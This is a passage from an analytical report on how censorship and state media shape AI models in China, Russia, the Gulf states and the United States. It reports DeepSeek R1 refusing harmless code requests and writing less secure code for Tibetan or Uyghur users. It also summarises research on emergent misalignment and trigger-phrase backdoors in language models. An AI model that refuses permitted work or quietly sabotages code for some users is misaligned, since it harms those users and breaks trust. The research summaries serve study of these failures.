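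Without any such detail, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When the researchers wrote that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, an increase of 8 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike rounded up to almost 50%. When R1 wrote a website for a Uyghur community centre, it left out the checks that keep strangers from seeing users' data. A matching site for a football fan club had milder flaws.

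R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of attempts. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its written reasoning and then declined to produce it. The code itself was harmless, so these refusals must be a side effect of political training.

The insecure code is harder to interpret. CrowdStrike tried many combinations of tasks and sensitive terms and put the largest increase in its headline, so the typical effect must be smaller. The largest of many results is also more likely to be due to chance than a single result chosen in advance. And a word like "Tibet" could change the code for reasons other than censorship. The model's training text might have contained such words near poor or outdated code, or any odd detail in a prompt might make its code less secure.

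A less political explanation may be that R1 writes worse code for any customer it was trained to treat as suspect. In earlier CrowdStrike results, which the Washington Post reported in September 2025, the rate of flaws in industrial control software rose from 22.8% to 42.1% when the customer was the Islamic State. That was a bigger increase than for Tibet, and almost any developer would train a model to treat requests from the Islamic State with caution. If this explanation is right, the Party's influence lies in having Tibetans and Uyghurs treated as suspect too.

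CrowdStrike suggested that R1's insecure code was a side effect of political training, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write it. CrowdStrike sells protection against this kind of flaw, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication, although one wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give the same tasks to R1, to the less censored DeepSeek-V3 and to Perplexity's retrained version of R1. If the original R1 alone wrote worse code when a task mentioned Tibet, political post-training would be the likely cause.

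### Whether false answers spread

CrowdStrike's explanation draws on research into emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code that came with no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The retrained model also became less truthful on general factual questions.

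Later work trained models on false statements instead of bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that training a model on wrong advice in one area, such as health or car maintenance, could make it misbehave in others. *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), by Xuhao Hu and colleagues, tested honesty and found that mixing as little as 1% of harmful or incorrect examples into ordinary training data was enough to reduce honest behaviour by over 20%. So it is quite possible that training a model to lie about one subject affects what it says about others.

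But Chinese developers aren't doing quite the same thing. Betley and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the apparent intention matters as well as the content. A model that learns the official account of Tiananmen may be learning to follow the rules of its country rather than to deceive people. OpenAI's researchers found that a few hundred good examples could undo most of the damage, and a commercial chatbot is trained on far more than that.

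Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. That model misbehaved on other subjects only when the prompt contained the phrase. Political training might work similarly, with words like "Tibet" as the trigger, which would fit CrowdStrike's results. The problem would then be easy to miss, because a general test of honesty or programming contains few such words.

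Chinese models give odd answers about the Great Wall and other countries' minorities, but these subjects are close to the censored ones, so the spillover from political training seems limited so far. Nobody seems to have shown that such training makes a Chinese model less honest about medicine or engineering. A researcher could test this by training one copy of a pretrained open-weight model to give the Party's answers to a few hundred political questions and another copy to answer the same questions accurately, then comparing the two on other subjects.

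## Political requirements in Russia, the Gulf states and the United States

China's record alone can't show what authoritarian rule does to AI, because China also has a huge economy, many engineers and limited access to the best chips, any of which could explain that record. Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are also authoritarian, but they differ from China in size, wealth and access to chips. The United States is a democracy, and its government has begun to put political conditions on the AI it buys.

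### The laws behind Russian chatbots

The state-controlled bank Sberbank makes GigaChat, and the search company Yandex makes YandexGPT, which also runs the company's voice assistant, Alice. Both companies are subject to Russia's general speech laws, which restrict what anyone may publish about the war in Ukraine, "extremism" and the people and organisations that the state labels foreign agents. Some of these laws carry prison sentences.

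In May 2024 Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Kraynov, explained at a forum why the company's chatbot, Alice, dodged questions about the war. "Avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now", he said, because a bad answer would probably have led to a ban. Yandex also risked prosecution for a wrong answer, whereas silence drew only criticism. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024), the head of the president's Human Rights Council complained that Alice wouldn't discuss the status of Donetsk or the killing of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. Another council member, Igor Ashmanov, said that a child should get one answer, not several points of view.

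Russia's first law specifically about AI took effect in September 2026. It covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters and creates two privileged categories, which start in March 2027. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control at every stage, and the developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training. A "national" model may use foreign components with open-source licences. Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and the state must confirm that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

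The law does not list forbidden questions. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) predicts that the values check will make developers more cautious than the law requires. It also quotes a deputy minister from the ministry that drafted the law, who said in April that AI should have censorship at both the input and the output, which describes filters around a model.

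China requires filing for every general chatbot offered to the public, but the Russian law puts its special duties only on developers who want the "sovereign" or "national" label for their models. An earlier draft would have regulated the whole AI market. The labels are valuable because the government may reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for models that carry them, according to Interfax (2026). The Russian magazine Profile reported in November that the digital minister expects at least two sovereign models by spring 2027 and wants schools, hospitals and government offices to give the approved models priority. In return for the special duties, the law lets developers train sovereign and national models on any copyrighted work that they obtained lawfully or that is freely accessible, which increases their supply of data.

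Older laws also affect the data used to train AI models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model built outside Russia, whose developers filtered Russian web text by topic because most of it comes from a country where writers can't lawfully contradict the state on subjects such as gay rights. A Russian developer that wants a model to write good Russian has to use much of the same text.

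### What GigaChat and YandexGPT refuse to answer

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. The models refused in 3.3% of the 156,486 answers, but GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, and they refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. *Censored AI*, an article by the Lithuanian advocacy group Respublica, puts YandexGPT's refusal rate in Russian at 27%.

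Many of the Russian refusals used identical wording for different people, which suggests that a filter had replaced the model's answer. When asked about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page. YandexGPT also refused fairly often in varied wording. Those refusals could come from post-training, or the model may have lacked information about the person, which is quite plausible because the researchers used a "Lite" version.

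Noels and colleagues also checked whether answers left out crimes or achievements that at least 80% of the models mentioned. YandexGPT left out more than most. But it also gave shorter answers, and most of the models it was compared with were Western, so the omissions are weaker evidence of censorship than the refusals.

The filters can be crude. For *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* (2025), journalists at the exiled Russian news site Meduza asked GigaChat how the opposition leader Alexey Navalny died, what kind of political regime Russia has, and directly about Tiananmen Square. It refused to answer all three questions. But when they described the photograph of a man standing in front of tanks in Beijing, it gave an account of the massacre, which is consistent with a filter that reacts to certain words.

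Sberbank's image generator, Kandinsky, shows a similar pattern. It blocked 49% of prompts about the war in Ukraine, while the American generator Midjourney blocked none, according to *Generic visuality of war?* (2025). Kandinsky even blocked some prompts that used the Kremlin's own term, the "liberation" of Ukrainian cities. A developer trying to spread the official account would have allowed those prompts, so Sberbank probably wanted to avoid the subject.

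Some evidence suggests that the GigaChat model is much less restricted than the service around it. The LessWrong user iva ran the published parameters of GigaChat 3 without Sberbank's filters and asked it 21 sensitive questions (*iva's Shortform*). In Russian, the model refused three and gave pro-Russian answers to three. GPT-4o also gave three pro-Russian answers. Alibaba's Qwen3 gave pro-Party answers to 19 of 21 questions that are sensitive in China. This was a quick check in which Claude wrote the questions and judged the answers, but a few errors of judgement could not explain the difference between 3 and 19.

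GigaChat's developers have also had to correct it after release. In August 2025 it was recommending Meduza and other outlets that the Russian authorities had banned or labelled. After journalists noticed, it switched to recommending only state-controlled media, as Meduza's *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’* (2025) reports.

Alice, by contrast, may have moved from refusing to answer to repeating propaganda. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, asked six chatbots seven questions about well-documented facts of the war, such as whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre. In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account in 86% of its answers and never refused. In English, it refused 86% of the same questions. Samokhodskyi also recorded a video of the service replacing Alice's correct English answer about Bucha with a refusal. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's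 war in Ukraine*, adds that in Ukrainian, Alice mostly refused to answer or repeated the Kremlin's line.

These results seem to contradict those of Noels and colleagues, who found that YandexGPT refused most often in Russian. But Samokhodskyi tested the finished assistant, at least a year later, and asked about the war instead of about people. Yandex may also have given in to the officials who wanted one answer. The sample is too small to settle this, since the 86% is six of seven questions. Even if those seven were a random sample of all questions about the war, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to over 99%.

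### Sanctions, chips and emigration

Russia trails the United States and China in AI. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, and Yandex's Kraynov both acknowledged this at a security conference in September 2026, according to the Russian business site BFM.ru. Participants expected the shortage of computing power to widen the gap.

GigaChat is the most independent of the Russian models. Its developers trained it from scratch for Russian, according to *GigaChat Family* (2025). But almost all of Russia's other major AI systems are built on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Gref has accused Yandex of making YandexGPT-5 by retraining Qwen, which Yandex denies. Even on Yandex's own platform for business customers, Yandex's models handled only 54% of the text in the first half of 2026, while Qwen and DeepSeek together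 handled about 35%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

The best explanation for the lag is a shortage of chips. Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Atlantic Council. The figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian server maker that depends on such grey-market imports. Russian factories can mass-produce only chips of 90 to 180 nanometres, according to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. That was the industry standard in the early 2000s. Sberbank hopes to run GigaChat on Chinese chips but has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to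 power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026).

Many skilled people have also left. The founder of Yandex, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that signed a deal worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with computing power. Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that a company in Russia could never have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies looking at its data.

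Kiselev, an economist, thinks the underlying problem is the concentration of power. He quotes the historian Loren Graham, who told a Russian business audience in 2016 that they wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning new technology without property rights, independent courts or political competition. Iran supports his argument, since its technology boom in the 2010s ended when members of the elite seized the successful companies. But China is a counterexample to his broader claim that any regime in which a small circle holds all the power is destined for technological stagnation. Kiselev himself names DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT as a force transforming the world economy. Weak property rights may well have hurt Russian AI, but authoritarian rule doesn't always hold AI back.

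The effect of censorship on Russian AI is hard to isolate because the invasion, the harshest speech laws, the sanctions and the largest wave of emigration all came in 2022. Yandex launched YandexGPT in May 2023, so there is no prewar version to compare it with. The effect is probably small, since most of the restrictions the tests found seem to be external filters. Authoritarian rule has probably harmed Russian AI much more through the decision to invade Ukraine than through the restrictions on chatbots.

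### Falcon, K2 Think and ALLaM

The Gulf states have had an easier time buying chips. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon, a family of open-weight models. The institute trained them from scratch, mostly on filtered web pages, rather than adapting another country's model. It still relied on American companies for chips and data centres, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud to train the largest version, which has 180 billion parameters.

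K2 Think, which a state-founded university in Abu Dhabi released in 2025, also depends on China. Its developers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B further to reason. *K2-Think* (2025) says they chose it because it was small enough for quick experiments and nobody had yet tuned it for reasoning. They started from the version before Alibaba's post-training, so K2 Think should have picked up less Chinese political censorship than a model built on the finished chatbot. It still learned most of its facts from data that Alibaba chose. The later *K2-V2* (2025) lists 12 models used in its experiments, seven of them Chinese. Open-weight models are the natural comparison for a university lab, and by then China was making many of the best ones.

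The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, developed ALLaM for Arabic and English. Three of the first four versions started from the parameters of Llama 2, an American model made by Meta, and the developers trained only one small version from scratch, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026). They also extended the vocabulary so that the model could process Arabic in fewer pieces. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, later used a 34-billion-parameter version for its public chatbot.

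This approach worked well for Arabic. *ALLaM* (2024) reports that in the developers' own tests, people rated a 13-billion-parameter version of ALLaM level with Command R+, a much larger Canadian model, and behind only GPT-4. But being good at Arabic in 2024 is far from competing with the best models on programming or science, and a model that starts from Llama 2 owes much of its ability to Meta's data and computing power.

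Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still need US government approval to buy advanced American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both have strict speech laws. Saudi Arabia's 2017 counterterrorism law sets a prison term of five to ten years for portraying the king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute. A 2021 Emirati law punishes people who mock the state or harm its reputation online. A company that runs a chatbot in either country has much the same reason to be cautious as Yandex has in Russia.

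The published tests of ALLaM reveal little about how cautiously it answers questions about rulers or religion. The developers' evaluation included ten questions on politics, one of its seven subjects, but the human evaluators compared the quality of the answers and did not look for censorship. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) tested Humain's chatbot with 23 prompts, five times each. The categories included dialects, arithmetic, factual knowledge and resistance to harmful requests, but none was specifically about rulers or religion.

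A better test could use the method in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked models to write flyers and poems critical of governments and found that refusal rates varied by jurisdiction. Such a test would need other models for comparison, because models can refuse requests in Arabic for reasons other than Gulf politics. In the study by Noels and colleagues, the French model Mistral refused more often in Arabic than in any other language.

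### American purchasing rules

In the United States, the federal government's political requirements for chatbots apply to the ones it buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said the order's main target was diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

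The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, explained how to apply the order that December. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A model could therefore write a campaign speech on request. The order also gives companies some freedom in how they comply and allows exceptions for national security systems.

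Companies that break the terms can lose the contract, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns, but they can still sell the same chatbot to everyone else. In China, a company that refuses to correct its chatbot can lose the right to offer it to the public. The American guidance is also fairly weak in practice. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and putting little pressure on existing contracts. Axios thought it read like ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts.

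The wording is still of some concern, because "truth-seeking" is about as vague as the demand for truth and objectivity in China's draft rules of 2023, and in both cases the government decides whether a company has complied. A company that wants federal contracts might also apply the government's preferences to all its users to avoid paying for two versions of its model. Russia's new law is partly similar, since it also relies on the state's power as a customer. But an American company that doesn't want the state's business can publish a chatbot that criticises the president, while a Russian one could face prosecution for a chatbot that describes Bucha accurately.

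American models refuse political questions, but companies have their own reasons for this. Noels and colleagues found that Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. They collected their data before the July 2025 order, so it can't have caused these refusals.

### Government access before release

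A second dispute, in 2026, was over the public release of models. In June an executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing system. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

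Several critics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, as did Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* in October. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) objected that the administration reportedly completed the framework in August but didn't publish it. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the process "almost vibes-based". Axios' *AI+ Government* used the term "shadow AI policy" for the series of interventions in particular companies, made without clear rules.

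The government said it feared that the models could help hackers, so these measures were safeguards against misuse, not political censorship. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that Washington could still come to "mirror Beijing very quickly". If a company can't earn money from a new model until the White House approves it, an administration can ask for concessions. It might start with reasonable requests about hacking and later ask for changes to political answers.

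Courts are supposed to prevent this. Just Security argues that judges would quickly block any mandatory permit system that Congress had not authorised. American constitutional law also makes it especially hard for the government to justify prior restraint, which means stopping speech before publication. Chinese companies have no comparable protection against the Party.

But this protection has two gaps. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under existing export control powers, so the argument that the government lacks authority doesn't clearly apply. And a court can only help a company that sues. A company that depends on the government for contracts, chip exports or quick approval of its next model may prefer to cooperate, and if its cooperation is officially voluntary, it may have no order to challenge. The framework's secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't tell what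 the government asked for.

The critics are right that the difference is shrinking, but it remains large. The American government has shown that it can delay a model. None of these critics describes a case in which it made a company change a chatbot's political answers to the public. If the government did this and the courts allowed it, political control in the United States would be much closer to China's.

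The delays matter for the race argument even if the government never interferes with political answers. RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. The race argument assumes that the United States is racing, but it slowed itself down because of the danger of the models.

### What best predicts capability

| Country | Who sets political limits | Where the limits act | What tests show | Capability |
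|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Internet regulator, for public chatbots | Data, post-training and filters | Many refusals and official accounts | Roughly four to eight months behind in 2026 |
| Russia | General speech laws, and a values check from 2027 | Mostly filters, on the available evidence | Many refusals in Russian, some propaganda | Well behind, partly reliant on Chinese models |
| UAE | General speech laws | Unclear | Unclear for rulers and religion | Behind, with K2 Think built on Qwen |
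| Saudi Arabia | General speech laws | Unclear | Unclear for rulers and religion | Strong in Arabic, with most early versions built on Llama 2 |
| United States | Federal buyers, through contracts | Mostly left to the company | Few refusals on most political questions | Leads |

Regime type is a poor guide to AI capability in these five countries. The United States, the only democracy, leads, but the four authoritarian states range from a few months behind to dependent on other countries' models. Wealth per person is no better a guide, because the Emirates are far richer than China by that measure but less capable in AI. The total size of the economy is a better guide, since the two most capable countries, the United States and China, also have by far the largest economies.

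Of the possible explanations for these countries' relative positions in AI, computing power fits best. The United States has by far the most and China comes next, while Russia can hardly buy chips at all. The French company Mistral also fits this pattern, because it works in a democracy but trails the American leaders, which have far more computing power. Permission to buy chips is not enough, however. The Gulf states can buy American chips but still built several of their models on foreign models, perhaps because it takes years to build data centres and gather people who know how to use them.

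Five countries are too few to separate these causes, and the causes also affect one another. Rich countries can buy more chips and pay researchers more. The United States restricts chip sales to China and Russia because it sees their governments as threats, so some of the apparent effect of chips is an indirect effect of regime type and foreign policy. The cases also aren't independent, because some of K2 Think's ability comes from Alibaba's model and some of ALLaM's comes from Meta's. Comparing national models therefore partly means comparing the foreign models each country chose. The models also lack a common score. GigaChat's developers test it mainly in Russian and ALLaM's test it mainly in Arabic, where the leading American models have less of an advantage.

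The Gulf may provide better evidence over the next few years. If Humain and the Emirati labs get the chips Washington has approved and, under current speech laws, train models from scratch that come close to the best, it would be hard to argue that censorship is a serious obstacle. If they have plenty of chips and still fall behind, Kiselev's argument about institutions would look stronger, although a shortage of experienced researchers could also explain that result.

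## How authoritarian media and speech laws affect American models

The Chinese government controls much of what people publish in Chinese, and American companies train their models on that text. It can therefore influence a chatbot's answers even though it can't order OpenAI or Anthropic to change them. American models also seem to learn which rulers it is dangerous to criticise, and may then refuse to criticise them even for users in free countries. Researchers published a large study of each effect in 2026. Both effects weaken premise 3 of the race argument, that a rival's lead would be worse. Some opponents of racing argue that competition itself causes these effects.

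### What censorship removes

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts studied the effect of missing text by comparing two Chinese-language encyclopedias. Baidu Baike belongs to Baidu, which has to obey Chinese censors. Volunteers write Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks.

At the time, developers often began by giving each word an embedding, a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. If an encyclopedia mostly mentions protests alongside riots and disorder, the embedding for "protest" will be close to the one for "disorder", and software that uses the embeddings inherits the association.

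Yang and Roberts found that word embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy, freedom and collective action. The differences carried over to software that used the embeddings to sort news headlines by tone.

The comparison can't separate censors' deletions from other differences, because the encyclopedias have different writers, and a Baidu contributor who knows the rules may avoid a subject without being told to. Modern chatbots also learn from far more than an encyclopedia, so a missing article matters less if the same facts appear elsewhere. But the gap is harder to fill when the state also publishes a lot of its own text.

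### State text on the open web

Yang and Roberts later joined a team that studied what the state adds to training data. For *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026), the team used two collections of state-coordinated media. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the other about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl.

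They compared documents by the five-word sequences they share. Roughly, two documents with 100 different sequences each, 20 of them in common, have a similarity of 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either between the two documents or from a third text, and the other judged that 95% did.

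More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

In the team's best-known comparison, 41 times as many documents matched state media as came from Chinese Wikipedia. This is a little unfair to Wikipedia, because it counts state text wherever it was copied but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied text from both, they found 12 times as many matches for state media, which is a better figure and still very high.

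Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through "newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages". A developer who only blocked official websites would therefore miss most of these documents.

The 1.64% is a rough measure. Most of the matching pages copy only a passage, so the share of text written by the state is lower than 1.64%. But the two collections contain only a fraction of what the Chinese state controls, and the match rate was higher when the researchers used articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the evening news on state television.

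CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't say what they train on, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised state text. They chose the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. Near copies counted if they needed fewer than 40 edits per 100 characters to match. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed from 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

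Models memorise only a small part of their training text, so these rates are good evidence that the companies' data included state phrases. The rates don't show that the phrases changed the opinions the models express, because a model would also learn an official slogan from a critical article that quotes it.

### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers needed a model they could train themselves. They chose a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which had seen little Chinese text and almost no Chinese state media. They gave separate copies further pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

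- news that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX

Every copy then went through the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a base model without the extra pretraining.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to Beijing almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. After training each retrained model on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The base model and the model trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state media called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country that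 "fully reflects people's democracy".

Unscripted state media had a weaker effect, so Chinese journalists' usual way of writing about these events can't fully explain the result, and the scripts themselves seem to matter. But the 80% figure measures only how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer description counts the same as a denial that China is an autocracy.

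The experiment may also exaggerate the effect. The model was trained on the scripted articles last, and later training tends to have a stronger effect, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. A commercial model is trained on state text mixed with everything else, and then goes through much more post-training than this one did.

The effect was strongest when the researchers asked questions in Simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It spread most to Traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, in order of how much written text they share with Simplified Chinese. English answers changed too. If commercial models have learned from the same material, their answers should be more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

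### The same question in Chinese and English

*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) cites research in which ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It answered that China is not generally considered one when asked in English, but that this depends on how you define democracy when asked in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in English and Chinese. They translated each answer into the other language, so that nine research assistants could compare the two without knowing which language the model had used. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

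AI judges made the same comparison with a larger set of questions and four models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the larger gap, so greater capability doesn't seem to remove the problem. The researchers checked the AI judges against human ratings and found little bias.

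They also got similar results when they repeated the test with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Half of the political requests in their sample of Chinese ChatGPT conversations were for help with writing, such as school essays and work documents, so some of the slant may end up in text that people hand in or publish under their own names.

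The language gap alone doesn't show that the state caused it, because people writing in Chinese may be more positive about China than people writing in English even without government influence. Waight and colleagues recognise this as the main alternative explanation they have to rule out. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which fits the influence of state media better than it fits ordinary patriotism. But Chinese writers may have their own reasons for liking Russia.

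Another possibility is that post-training teaches a model to suit its answers to the audience it infers from the user's language. Companies could have done this deliberately or by accident, for instance because the people rating Chinese answers preferred a different tone. Outsiders cannot separate this from the effect of the pretraining data without the companies' training records.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found a pattern consistent with the language comparison when it asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. The chatbots repeated the claims more often in Mandarin than in English. NewsGuard attributes this to the sources and systems that chatbots rely on in each language. State media can therefore reach users through web search even if a developer has removed it from the training data.

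### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media is the cause, the same thing should happen in other countries. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This rule excludes languages such as English, Spanish and Arabic, which people write under many different governments. For each country, they asked four models a set of about 134 questions on its politics, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

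In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries, language made little difference or the national-language answers were slightly more critical.

This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from free ones in many other ways. Some of their languages, such as Turkmen, probably have relatively little text online, so a model might give vaguer answers in them. If that explained the pattern, vague or polite answers should appear on every subject, but the researchers did not find the pattern when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages. They still found the original pattern when they used Spanish instead of English for comparison.

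Waight and colleagues accept that each piece of evidence has other possible explanations, some more benign than state influence, but argue that state influence best explains all of the evidence together. This is reasonable, because the training experiment shows that scripted news can cause the slant, the memorised phrases show that commercial models were probably trained on such news, and the slant appears where the theory predicts it. The study lacks a commercial model trained without state media, which only the companies could provide.

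Any institution that publishes a lot of text with consistent wording could influence models this way, not only an authoritarian state. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health agencies do. Authoritarian governments have the added advantage of being able to silence people who disagree.

### The newest models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it came out the companies had retired nearly all the models it covered. The team therefore repeated its tests on current models, according to its Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. *Model Audit*, a page on the team's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than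 in English.

The 37-country pattern also held. *Cross-National Audit* describes one change of method, leaving out questions that a model refused in either language. This removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5, so the two models' results rest on rather different sets of questions.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models also completed more of the state phrases. The size of the increase is uncertain because only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, and because their test counted a match anywhere in the answer, while the original test checked only the beginning.

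Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English can understate its bias. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was the more favourable only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly pro-Beijing. They described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", a party slogan.

To compare models directly, the team used a Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each model in each language is a player with a strength *s*, and the chance that player A's answer looks more favourable to China than player B's is

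P(A wins) = *s*ᴬ / (*s*ᴬ + *s*ᴮ)

V4 Pro ranked as the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. At those odds, its answer would be judged more pro-China than the average model's 40 times out of 41, or about 98% of the time. *Cross-Model Audit* lists two AI judges for this ranking, one of which was also a DeepSeek model.

In the original paper, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions. So American models do pick up a slant from controlled media, but it is much smaller than the slant in a model made under Chinese rules. The slant in American models somewhat weakens premise 3 of the race argument, mainly for people who use these models in Chinese or in the language of another country with a controlled press.

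### Refusing to criticise foreign rulers

American models sometimes refuse to criticise certain rulers at all, so even users who write in English can run into foreign speech restrictions. The Oversight Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy". In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, eight American and two from DeepSeek. It chose five places that actively punish some criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

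For each place, the Board named four targets, such as the king, the government or the ruling party. It asked every model five times for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target. It also asked for opinions and material about violence. The Board switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, so the refusals came from the models. It sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

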